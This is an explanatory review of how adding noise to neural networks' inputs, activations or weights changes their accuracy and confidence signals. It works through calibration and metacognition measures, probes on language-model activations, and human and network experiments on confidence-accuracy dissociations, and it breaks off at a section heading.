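# How adding noise to trained neural networks affects their internal error and confidence signals

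## Error signals, confidence signals and kinds of noise

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an answer through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers learned in training. Trained networks make mistakes, and they tend to assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. The numbers computed inside the network also tend to differ between right and wrong answers. An error signal is any quantity, inside a network or read from it, that differs in this way. A confidence signal is a narrower term for a quantity that serves as the network's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers can add random values to a network, which is called noise injection, and measure how this changes its answers and these signals. Noise could reduce a network's accuracy while its confidence still distinguished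 right answers from wrong ones, or it could make the confidence meaningless without reducing accuracy.

### From input to answer

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies its incoming list by a table of numbers called weights, adds a second list called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which form the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the final outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights and biases then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

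The last layer of a classifier (a network that picks one of several labels) produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label with the highest probability is the answer, and its probability is the usual measure of confidence. A language model does the same over a vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers often correct this product for length, because long answers otherwise get low probabilities whatever their content.

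### Where the signals are

Reading a classifier's output probabilities requires no extra computation, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes the highest softmax probability as the standard baseline for predicting failures. This probability can be too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one on the same photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but far too confident. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) points out that when an input is far from anything in the training data, softmax can even assign a probability of 1 to a label that the data never supported.

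A second option is to train a separate confidence output. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains an auxiliary network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The true label is unknown when the system is in use, so ConfidNet's prediction of this probability serves as the confidence score. But such a network has to learn from the classifier's mistakes, and a classifier with very high training accuracy makes few or none on its training data.

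Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model a question with its own earlier answer and had it choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Verbal ratings are coarse: *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. It is unsettled whether verbal ratings or token probabilities are better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can depend on the measure used to compare them, even for the same answers.

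Token probabilities and verbal confidence ratings may not measure the same thing. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds information about accuracy along one direction in a model's activations and verbal confidence along another, almost at right angles to the first. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that token probabilities and verbal ratings are both lossy readouts of a richer internal state. Noise could therefore damage one without damaging the other, so an experiment that records only verbal ratings is weak evidence about token probabilities.

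The last place to look is the activations themselves, with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool for studying what each layer contributes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe for correctness in a few steps:

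1. Feed the model thousands of trivia questions and store the activations at the last token of each question, before any answer exists.
2. Let the model answer, and grade the answers.
3. Average the stored activations over the questions that it got right, and separately over those that it got wrong.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in activation space, and how far a new question's activations lie along that direction is its score.

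As few as 160 examples gave a usable direction, which carried over from trivia to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals but was close to useless on school mathematics problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics directly and did better, but found that the signal weakened as the model reasoned for longer. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between low and high reasoning effort, while the probe's type-2 AUROC (a score explained below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was probably present in a form that a linear probe misses.

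A successful probe shows that someone with graded answers can extract information from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. There are also two less interesting explanations to rule out. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a probe with access to the numbers in a sum learns to do the sum itself. The information may also be available in the visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, while a separate language model that read only the visible text reached 0.770. A probe's output is therefore at least an error signal, but calling it a confidence signal requires further evidence that the network uses it as one.

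### Measuring a signal

First-order performance is how often the network's answers are correct. The other measures describe how confidence relates to correctness, and most come from the psychology of metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines metacognition as a system's knowledge about its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Psychologists call a judgment about the world "type 1" and a judgment about one's own answer "type 2".

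Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain the type-2 AUROC as follows. Choose a confidence threshold. Count the share of correct answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. Repeat for every threshold and plot the first share against the second. The area under the resulting curve is the type-2 AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, and this second description makes it easy to compute by hand. Take six answers, four of them correct:

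| Answer | Correct? | Confidence | Confidence × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | no | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| D | yes | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| E | yes | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| F | no | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Pairing each of the four correct answers with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. All four correct answers have higher confidence than F, which gives 4 points. A has higher confidence than C (1 point), B ties with C (half a point), and D and E have lower confidence than C (no points). The total is 5.5 out of 8, so the type-2 AUROC is 0.69.

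Halving all the confidence values, as in the last column, doesn't change their order, so every comparison has the same result and the AUROC is still 0.69. But halving worsens calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. The network was right on 67% of the questions. Its average confidence was 72% before the halving, a little too high, and 36% after it, much too low.

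The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With two bins, one up to 0.5 and one above it, answer F is the only one in the lower bin, with a gap of 0.5. The other five have an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.76, a gap of 0.04. The ECE is (1/6 × 0.5) + (5/6 × 0.04) = 0.12. After the halving, all six answers fall into the lower bin and the ECE is 0.31. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the original ECE would have been 0.05. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list this sensitivity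 among the measure's main weaknesses and complain that researchers rarely justify their bins.

Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. A network that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse case, a system with 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is massively overconfident. In an experiment with noise, a rise in ECE may therefore reflect only a general shift in confidence that leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged.

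Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated their models by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before softmax. They stated that this leaves AUROC unchanged, but that is strictly true only with two options. With four options, logits of 2, 1.9, −10 and −10 give a top probability of 0.52, and logits of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.48. Doubling all the logits changes these to 0.55 and 0.71, so the second set now has the higher top probability. Noise that only shrinks or stretches the logits can therefore change AUROC in principle, though the effect may be small in practice.

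AUROC also depends on first-order performance, a complication that matters a good deal when noise lowers accuracy. The measure meta-d' is an attempt to take this into account. It starts from d', a measure of first-order performance in tasks with two possible stimuli, S1 and S2:

d' = z(share of S2 trials answered "S2") − z(share of S1 trials answered "S2")

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Shares of 0.84 and 0.16 give 1 − (−1) = 2, so the internal evidence for the two stimuli is centred two standard deviations apart. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 who used all of that evidence to rate confidence would produce a predictable pattern of ratings. Meta-d' is calculated in reverse, from the observed ratings to the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce them. The ratio meta-d'/d' is the standard measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is how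 well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to what first-order performance would allow. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost before the confidence rating. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks with sentences and found ratios from about 0.65 to about 0.90.

The ratio becomes erratic when d' is small, as Fleming and Lau warn, and strong noise pushes d' towards zero. The ratio also requires a two-way decision. Cacioli first applied it to open-ended questions, then withdrew those results because, without such a decision, the calculation forces the ratio to near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli now divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) by the total uncertainty about correctness.

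In the same work, Cacioli's automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. After the grading was fixed, the model that had ranked first of four for informative confidence dropped to third. Noise can change how a language model phrases its answers, so a grader with this flaw could show an effect of noise where there is none.

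### Kinds of noise

Noise can be added to a network's inputs, activations or weights. Input noise changes the data before the network receives it, for example by adding a random value to each pixel of an image. Activation noise changes the numbers that pass between layers, and weight noise changes the numbers the network learned in training.

Weight noise and activation noise are closely related. Adding a value to a unit just before its nonlinear function has the same effect as adding that value to its bias. If W is a table of weights, h the incoming activations and E the noise added to the weights, the layer computes (W + E)h = Wh + Eh, which is the original result plus a disturbance, Eh. This disturbance grows with the size of h, so the same weight noise has a larger effect on inputs that produce strong activations. Weight noise also usually stays the same for a whole run, whereas an experimenter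 can draw new activation noise for every input or token.

They differ in form as well. The table shows what four common forms do to a single activation h.

| Form | New value of the activation | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | h plus a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a chosen standard deviation | yes |
| Uniform noise | h plus a draw from a fixed range, every value in it equally likely | yes |
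| Dropout | 0 with probability p, otherwise h/(1 − p) | yes |
| Mean ablation | the average of h over many examples | no |

Dividing by 1 − p in dropout keeps the activation's average value at h. DropConnect sets randomly chosen weights to zero instead of activations.

Uniform noise need not be centred on zero. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) drew values between 0 and 0.07, which is equivalent to a constant shift of 0.035 plus random variation around it. An effect of such noise could come from the shift, the variation or both. Their method also worked with zero-centred noise.

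Mean ablation is included as a natural control because it removes what an activation conveys about the current input without adding randomness. Gaussian noise adds randomness but preserves information about the original value, which averaging over enough noisy copies would recover. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first kind of intervention total and the second partial.

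They also separate two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can "spoof" those layers by feeding them values that suggest a different input or a combination that never came up in training. To estimate how much of the damage came from deletion, they searched for the constant that hurt the model least. In a small language model, for the typical component, this constant caused only 11% of the damage caused by setting the component to zero, and 33% of the damage from mean ablation. Most of the damage from those two methods therefore came from spoofing. Likewise, when a confidence signal collapses under random noise, the noise may have erased the signal, or it may have pushed the network into states where nothing downstream works normally.

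The remaining difference is when the noise is added. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, studied noise in inputs, activations, weights and several other places, but only during training, where its purpose is to make the finished network more robust and better calibrated. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trained networks on random inputs with random labels before showing them any real data, which reduced overconfidence later. In both cases the weights can adjust, because training continues with the noise or after it. Noise added only after training gives the weights no chance to adjust, so there is little reason to expect the same result. Dropout can be used at both stages, since a network trained with it can keep running with it afterwards.

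### One noisy run or many

"The effect of noise on confidence" can mean two things. One is the effect of noise on a signal that the network already has. To measure this, an experimenter runs each test question once with noise, records the answer and the confidence from that run, and computes the type-2 AUROC across questions. Repeating this at several noise strengths gives a dose-response curve, which plots the effect against the strength.

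An outside observer may also be able to get a new signal by running the same question many times with fresh noise and measuring how much the answers vary, which is called dispersion. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on, passing the same input through the network repeatedly, and treating the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues used the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all runs agree and grows as the answers scatter. In their example, a model answers an arithmetic problem three times and gets 3, 3 and 4. The two answers have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is −(2/3 × log 2/3) − (1/3 × log 1/3), or 0.64 with natural logarithms. The experiments on language models test whether high entropy marks wrong answers.

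A network's own confidence and the dispersion of its answers across noisy runs can differ in how well they signal errors. If a network always reports a confidence of 0.9, its type-2 AUROC is 0.5 in any single run, with or without noise. But its answers might be consistent across ten noisy runs on the questions it gets right and vary on those it gets wrong, which would give an observer a useful error signal. Another network's confidence might separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well, while the noise is too weak to change any of its answers. Dispersion is then zero on every question, so an observer can't use it to detect errors, but the network's confidence is as good as it was without noise.

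A network has no access to dispersion across runs during any single run, because each run is a separate computation and only the experimenter compares them. Better error detection from dispersion is therefore not evidence that noise has improved the network's monitoring of itself. Liu and colleagues also graded the majority answer over ten runs, whereas a single-run test grades the answer from that run.

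Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so their answers vary from run to run even without injected noise. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much they vary. Liu and colleagues first set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, so that any remaining variation had to come from the noise they had added.

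## Image classifiers and human observers: confidence that rises as accuracy falls

Adding noise to an image usually makes a classifier less accurate. In people, noise normally lowers both accuracy and confidence, according to *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026). But the same review describes well over 50 studies from the last 15 years in which confidence was higher in one condition than in another although accuracy was equal or lower. Some of these cases involve noise, and image classifiers can show the same pattern. A wider spread of internal evidence and a fixed threshold for high confidence could be enough to explain it.

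### How variance can raise confidence

Signal detection theory, the framework behind d' and meta-d', summarizes each trial of a two-way decision as a single number, the evidence. For example, if the task is to judge whether a striped pattern tilts left or right, the answer is "right" when the evidence is above zero and "left" when it is below zero. If the evidence for right-tilted patterns has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the answer is correct on 84% of those trials. If confidence is high whenever the evidence is above 1.5 or below −1.5, 31% of the answers on those trials get high confidence.

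If noise raises the standard deviation to 2 while the mean stays at 1, more of the distribution falls below zero, and accuracy drops to 69%. But more of it also lies above 1.5 or below −1.5, so the share of answers with high confidence rises to 51%. Only 79% of these high-confidence answers are correct, down from 98% without the noise. Low-confidence answers are correct 59% of the time, so confidence is still an error signal, though a weaker one.

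The result depends on the threshold staying fixed. If left-tilted patterns are equally common and produce evidence with a mean of −1, an answer based on evidence of 1.5 is 95% likely to be right when the standard deviation is 1, but only 68% likely when it is 2. An observer who knew about the noise and reserved high confidence for answers with a 95% chance of being right would have to move the threshold from 1.5 to 6, which fewer than 1% of answers would reach. Adding noise to a trained network doesn't move any thresholds, unless training has taught the network to give weaker outputs when its input is noisy.

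Noise doesn't always raise confidence, even with a fixed threshold. In the table, the threshold stays at 1.5 while the mean and standard deviation vary.

| Situation | Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy | High-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 84% | 31% |
| More variance | 1 | 2 | 69% | 51% |
| Stronger signal and more variance | 2 | 2 | 84% | 64% |
| Weaker signal and slightly more variance | 0.5 | 1.2 | 66% | 25% |
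| Easy task | 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 93% |
| Easy task, more variance | 3 | 2 | 93% | 79% |

Doubling both the mean and the standard deviation of the evidence leaves accuracy at 84% but doubles the share of high-confidence answers. If noise also weakens the average evidence, accuracy and confidence can fall together. They also fall together on an easy task, where most of the evidence is already beyond the threshold for high confidence and extra variance pushes some of it back below.

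### Equal accuracy and different confidence in networks

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, tested this account on image classifiers. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a whole image, and their internal evidence is open to direct measurement, which human evidence is not. The manipulation came from psychology, where it goes by the name of stimulus energy. The experimenter strengthens a feature that makes the task easier and at the same time a feature that makes it harder, so that accuracy stays the same. Shekhar and Rahnev did this in three ways:

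| Experiment | Image | Question | Makes it easier | Makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight noisy striped patches | Which way do they tilt on average? | Higher contrast | More varied tilts |
| 2 | Two striped patterns on top of each other | Which way does the stronger one tilt? | Higher contrast of the stronger pattern | Higher contrast of the weaker pattern |
| 3 | One striped patch | Which way does it tilt? | Higher contrast | More pixel noise |

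Shekhar and Rahnev used a small four-layer network and two much deeper ones, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The deep networks had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and Shekhar and Rahnev retrained their upper layers for the new tasks. For each task, they trained 25 copies of each network from different random starting points, on 10,000 images with widely varying contrast and variability. Each network had a single output between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more meant one answer and anything lower meant the other. Confidence was the larger of the output and 1 minus the output.

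To match accuracy, the researchers fixed the contrast at three levels and, for each level, searched for the amount of variability that brought accuracy to about 70%. They then tested the networks on 1,000 new images per level. In all nine combinations of network and task, accuracy did not differ significantly between levels, while confidence rose with energy. The networks were also very overconfident, with average confidence above 0.9 in most cases despite accuracy of about 70%. Temperature scaling did not remove the difference in confidence between energy levels, as expected, because a single temperature rescales the evidence by the same factor at every level.

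The evidence in the output layer changed as the variance account predicts. As energy increased, the average evidence for the two categories moved further apart and the spread around each average grew, again in all nine combinations. The wider separation made the task easier and the larger spread made it harder, so their effects on accuracy cancelled out. But both pushed evidence towards extreme values, which produce high confidence. The third row of the first table shows a simple version of this.

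Shekhar and Rahnev left open why energy changes the evidence in this way, but the settings of the third experiment may partly explain it. For the four-layer network, contrasts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 were paired with pixel noise of 0.42, 0.82 and 1.21, so the pattern and the noise grew by almost the same factor. A high-energy image was therefore roughly a low-energy image with everything except the grey background multiplied by three. If a network has small biases and its nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, its output grows by about the same factor as the image, which raises confidence without changing the answer. This can't be the full explanation, because in the two deep networks the noise only about doubled while the contrast tripled.

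Raising energy strengthens the signal as well as adding noise. When Shekhar and Rahnev raised only the variability in the four-layer network, the spread of the evidence grew but the two categories moved closer together. Confidence can then rise or fall, depending on which change is larger. The equal-accuracy result is therefore not evidence that noise alone makes networks more confident.

Shekhar and Rahnev also found that networks and people differ on a task in which observers judge whether eight coloured patches are on average closer to red or to blue. Higher energy makes the colour more intense and more variable between patches. At equal accuracy, people became less confident as energy increased, while all three networks became more confident. The networks' evidence again had a wider separation and a larger spread. One proposed explanation for the human result is that people give less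 weight to patches that look very unusual. According to Rahnev's review, this may not fully explain the result, and a similar reversal occurs with moving dots. The variance account describes the networks in all four tasks, but people in only some.

### Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex

In an older experiment, *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012) tried to add noise inside the human brain using transcranial magnetic stimulation. A coil held against the head gives a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the brain activity beneath it. Strong pulses to the visual cortex, at the back of the head, can cause phosphenes, which are flashes of light with no outside source. The researchers used phosphenes to find the right spot for each person, then set the pulse to 80% of the strength at which that person began to see them.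 Six of the eleven volunteers remained after the researchers excluded four who saw no phosphenes and one who performed at chance.

A small bar appeared for 33 milliseconds at the place where the person had seen phosphenes. The pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared, and the person pressed one of four buttons to report the bar's tilt and whether their confidence was high or low. In half of the blocks, the pulse went to the top of the head instead, to control for its sound and feel. Compared with the control, stimulating the visual cortex lowered d' in all six people, by 0.16 on average, or about 2.5% fewer correct answers. Confidence rose in five people and stayed the same in the sixth.

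The researchers fitted five models to the answers. In three, a single stream of evidence fed both the decision and the confidence rating, and the pulse changed the signal, the noise or both. The other two had separate conscious and unconscious streams, and only the conscious one affected confidence. In the best model, which had one stream and fixed thresholds, the pulse raised the standard deviation of the evidence by about 12%. After a correction for complexity, this model's weight of evidence was at least twice that of any other.

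The study had only six participants, and the researchers had asked them to use high and low confidence about equally often. Someone who noticed a drop in confidence during stimulation might have compensated for it. Rahnev and colleagues argue against this explanation because nobody noticed any difference between the two kinds of block. Compensation should also have grown with experience, but the gap in confidence was largest in the first pair of blocks (8.6 percentage points, then 2.1 and 3.6). Finally, compensation alone should have made confidence equal in the two conditions, not higher under stimulation.

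A more serious weakness of the magnetic pulse evidence is that nobody measured the noise. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) points out that the noise was inferred from behaviour alone. That study instead added randomness to the motion of dots on a screen, without changing the motion's average direction or strength. Recordings from motion-sensitive neurons confirmed that the signals became more variable while their mean stayed the same. According to Rahnev's review, the extra randomness made people more confident and faster without changing their accuracy. This study supports the mechanism better than the magnetic pulse does because the rise in variance was measured.

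Strong disturbances seem instead to lower confidence along with accuracy. *Microstimulation of area MT affects confidence much like a change in visual motion* (2014) describes monkeys judging the direction of moving dots while a current stimulated a motion area of their visual cortex. Higher currents reduced both accuracy and confidence. Rahnev and colleagues discuss a magnetic-stimulation study in which accuracy fell by about 20% and people also reported seeing less. They suggest that people notice such a large effect and adjust their thresholds, so the Rahnev account would apply only to small increases in variance. In another study, though, pulses too weak to cause phosphenes lowered both accuracy and reported visibility. It is less obvious that people noticed the effect in that case, and Rahnev and colleagues point instead to the larger, moving stimulus and the different brain area involved.

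### Noise that affects only confidence

When the decision and the confidence use the same evidence, as they have so far, noise can change accuracy and average confidence, but metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') should stay at 1. Human confidence ratings appear to contain additional errors, called metacognitive noise, that don't affect the decision. Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev (2019) used this to predict, in *Sensory Noise Increases Metacognitive Efficiency*, that more noise in the evidence should increase metacognitive efficiency.

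Let the evidence for a given stimulus vary with a standard deviation of 1, called the sensory noise. The confidence rating uses a copy of this evidence with separate noise added, also with a standard deviation of 1. The two quantities share the sensory noise but not the metacognitive noise, so their correlation is

sensory SD / √(sensory SD² + metacognitive SD²) = 1/√2 = 0.71

Doubling the sensory variance from 1 to 2 gives √2/√3 = 0.82, because a larger share of the variation in the rating now also affects the decision. In the model of Bang and colleagues, the same formula gives meta-d'/d'. If the two stimuli have means of 1 and −1, d' falls from 2 to 1.41 and accuracy from 84% to 76%, while meta-d' falls from 1.41 to 1.15. Confidence separates right from wrong answers less well, but metacognitive efficiency rises because d' falls proportionally more than meta-d'.

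Bang and colleagues tested the prediction in three experiments. In the first, twelve people practised detecting a striped patch in visual noise for seven days. Practice makes the internal response to a stimulus less variable, so efficiency should fall, and it did, even though d' rose. The people whose d' improved most also had the largest drop in efficiency. Better performance alone was probably not the cause, because the easier half of the images gave a much higher d' than the harder half (2.85 against 0.82) but about the same efficiency (0.98 against 1.02). In the second experiment, 178 people did 97 trials on each of two tasks online. Efficiency fell here too, and it fell faster on the task where people learned more.

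The third experiment raised the sensory noise instead, by pooling trials with different contrasts in the analysis. Twelve people had each completed 4,200 trials, and efficiency increased as the pooled contrasts became more different. But pooling trials of mixed difficulty can inflate the efficiency score by itself. A model without metacognitive noise also predicted a rise, with a slope of 0.026 compared with 0.048 in the data, so only about half of the effect is evidence for the theory. The training experiments are better evidence, though the first set the difficulty with a staircase, which makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, question the common assumption that staircases leave such scores unaffected.

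None of the three experiments increased sensory noise by adding noise to the images. Bang and colleagues avoided this because pixel noise might weaken the average evidence instead of making it more variable, and their formula predicts no change in efficiency when only the signal weakens. The later result from the four-layer network suggests they were right to be careful, because more variability there also reduced the separation between categories.

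A rise in meta-d'/d' under noise therefore does not show that self-monitoring has improved. In the worked example, the metacognitive noise stayed the same. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (2022) explains that the ratio does not fully correct for first-order performance when metacognitive noise is present. It proposes fitting a model of the whole process from stimulus to rating and estimating the metacognitive noise itself. That noise may also vary in size. *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making* reports more of it at confidence thresholds further from the boundary between the two answers.

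Metacognitive noise affects a network's confidence without affecting its answer, so whether a network can have it depends on how the confidence is computed. A softmax probability comes from the same logits as the answer, so noise in earlier layers reaches both. A separate confidence output or a verbal rating involves further computation, where noise can affect the confidence alone. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) built networks with one output for the label and another trained to predict the probability that the label was correct. In one test, they added noise only to the confidence output, to imitate the noise that builds up between a person's decision and their confidence rating.

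### Does confidence neglect evidence against the choice?

The most popular explanation for the effect of stimulus energy is that people choose by comparing the evidence for both options but base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose, which psychologists call positive evidence. This explanation does not rely on variance. Suppose a low-energy image gives 2 units of evidence for "right" and 1 for "left", and a high-energy image gives 4 and 3. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the choice should be equally reliable. But the evidence for the chosen option rises from 2 to 4, so confidence rises too.

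Shekhar and Rahnev argue that their networks make this explanation unnecessary. The networks' answer and confidence came from one output number, so there was no separate step at which confidence could ignore the evidence against the choice, yet the energy effect still appeared. Shekhar and Rahnev also ran a more specific test from earlier research, in which one stimulus has a fixed contrast and the contrast of the other varies. As the task gets easier, human meta-d' rises on trials where people choose the varying stimulus and falls on trials where they choose the fixed one. Psychologists had taken this crossover as strong support for the positive-evidence account. Each of the three network types produced it in two of the three tasks. It was absent from the second task in the four-layer network and from the third in the two deep networks, so it is less robust than the rise in confidence. These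 results make human behaviour weaker evidence that people use the positive-evidence rule, but they might still use it.

*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared possible rules for computing confidence against human ratings. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The comparison used RTNet, a network with noise in its weights. Training gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and the network draws new weights from these distributions at every time step, so the same image produces different evidence each time. A second module adds up the evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold, and the network gives that digit as its answer. The number of steps corresponds to the response time.

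Shekhar and colleagues then calculated confidence from the final totals in seven ways and fitted each version to the ratings. The difference between the two highest totals fit best. On a standard measure of fit, it beat the next best rule by about 12 points, the positive-evidence rule by 59 and the softmax probability by 70. This difference is similar to the distance from zero in the two-choice example at the start, and it also grows when all the evidence is stretched.

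The poor result for the positive-evidence rule may partly reflect the design of RTNet. The network decides when the accumulated evidence for one digit reaches a threshold, so the evidence for the chosen digit is nearly the same on every trial with that threshold. If the chosen digit has 6.1 on two trials and the runner-up has 5.8 on one and 2.0 on the other, the positive-evidence rule gives both trials the same confidence, while the difference rule gives 0.3 and 4.1. The researchers modelled instructions to be fast or accurate with thresholds of 3 and 6, respectively. The positive-evidence rule predicted average ratings of 2.94 and 3.77, the largest gap of any rule, while people's ratings hardly differed (3.31 and 3.33).

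RTNet's weights are noisy during both training and use, but the researchers varied the image noise and the decision threshold, not the strength of the weight noise, so this study also doesn't test the effect of weight noise. Image noise had the ordinary effect of lowering confidence. People's average confidence fell from 3.50 on the easier digits to 3.14 on the noisier ones, and the best of RTNet's seven confidence rules predicted a fall from 3.49 to 3.26. The other six rules also predicted a fall.

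Two other accounts treat the apparent neglect of contrary evidence as rational. Webb and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. They also used rewards to train a version on a tilt task, where it could decline to answer and receive a small guaranteed reward. When signal and noise increased together while accuracy stayed equal, all the networks became more confident or declined less often. Since training had pushed the networks to predict their own accuracy, the researchers asked whether this behavior might be the best strategy for the training images. They used another network to compress each of those images to two numbers and looked at how the categories were distributed.

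Each category's points formed a stretched cloud, with a ratio of 2.44 between its long and short axes, and the clouds lay at an angle of 51 degrees to each other. The textbook model assumes round clouds, for which the difference in evidence is the best measure of confidence. An ideal observer, which calculates the exact probability of being correct from the two evidence values, showed the same bias as the networks when it learned from the stretched clouds. Varied contrast in the training images was a major cause. With fixed contrast, the clouds were still stretched, but the angle between them shrank to 11 degrees. Changing the training images also changed the networks' biases as predicted.

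This account is compatible with the variance account, which describes what high-energy images do to the evidence. This one explains why training would link evidence to confidence in that way. The ideal observer's strategy is "rational" only in a narrow sense, because the observer has just two numbers per image and its strategy is the best one for the whole mixture of training images, not for each test condition. Accuracy was equal for high-energy and low-energy images, so an observer who could tell them apart would do better to be equally confident about both.

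In *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) show that the bias can arise without stretched clouds. Their observer has to choose between two options but also considers other possibilities. Confidence is the probability of the chosen option among all of them, calculated as a softmax over the evidence for each. Suppose the chosen option has evidence of 2 and its rival 0. If these are the only possibilities, confidence is 0.88, and adding 1 to the evidence for both leaves it unchanged. With eight further possibilities, each with evidence of 0, the same addition raises confidence from 0.45 to 0.65, because it increases the chosen option's lead over those eight while leaving its lead over the rival the same.

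Kozyra and colleagues also quantify the bias as the effect on confidence of evidence for the chosen possibility, divided by the effect of evidence for one unchosen possibility. This ratio is exactly 1 with two possibilities. If all the unchosen possibilities have equal evidence, it is the total number of possibilities minus 1, so with ten possibilities, evidence for the chosen one counts nine times as much as evidence for any other. The extra possibilities don't change which of the two answers the observer gives, but they make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

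To test this in networks, they retrained Webb and colleagues' network design on sets of two to ten digits and adjusted the images to keep accuracy at 55%. The gap in confidence between high-energy and low-energy images grew with the number of digits. But 55% is barely above chance with two digits and far above it with ten, so the networks with more digits also performed better relative to chance. The researchers report that the effect held at several levels of training accuracy, which only partly addresses this problem.

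The two rational accounts make different predictions about what happens when the question changes. Kozyra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose between two items and were sometimes asked for the less valuable one. The bias reversed immediately, and evidence for low value counted more. This is consistent with their model, because the new question changes which evidence supports the choice. A bias that comes from the statistics of the training images should not reverse so quickly, and the network would presumably need retraining first.

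## Networks trained with noise and tested at other noise levels

Shekhar and Rahnev's classifiers and RTNet were exposed to noise during training. Training fits a network's weights to the conditions at the time, including any noise. Adding noise to a network trained without it usually does harm, but for some networks trained with noise, removing it also increases the error. Most experiments on this question measured only task performance, and a few measured confidence.

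### Recurrent networks that work best with noise

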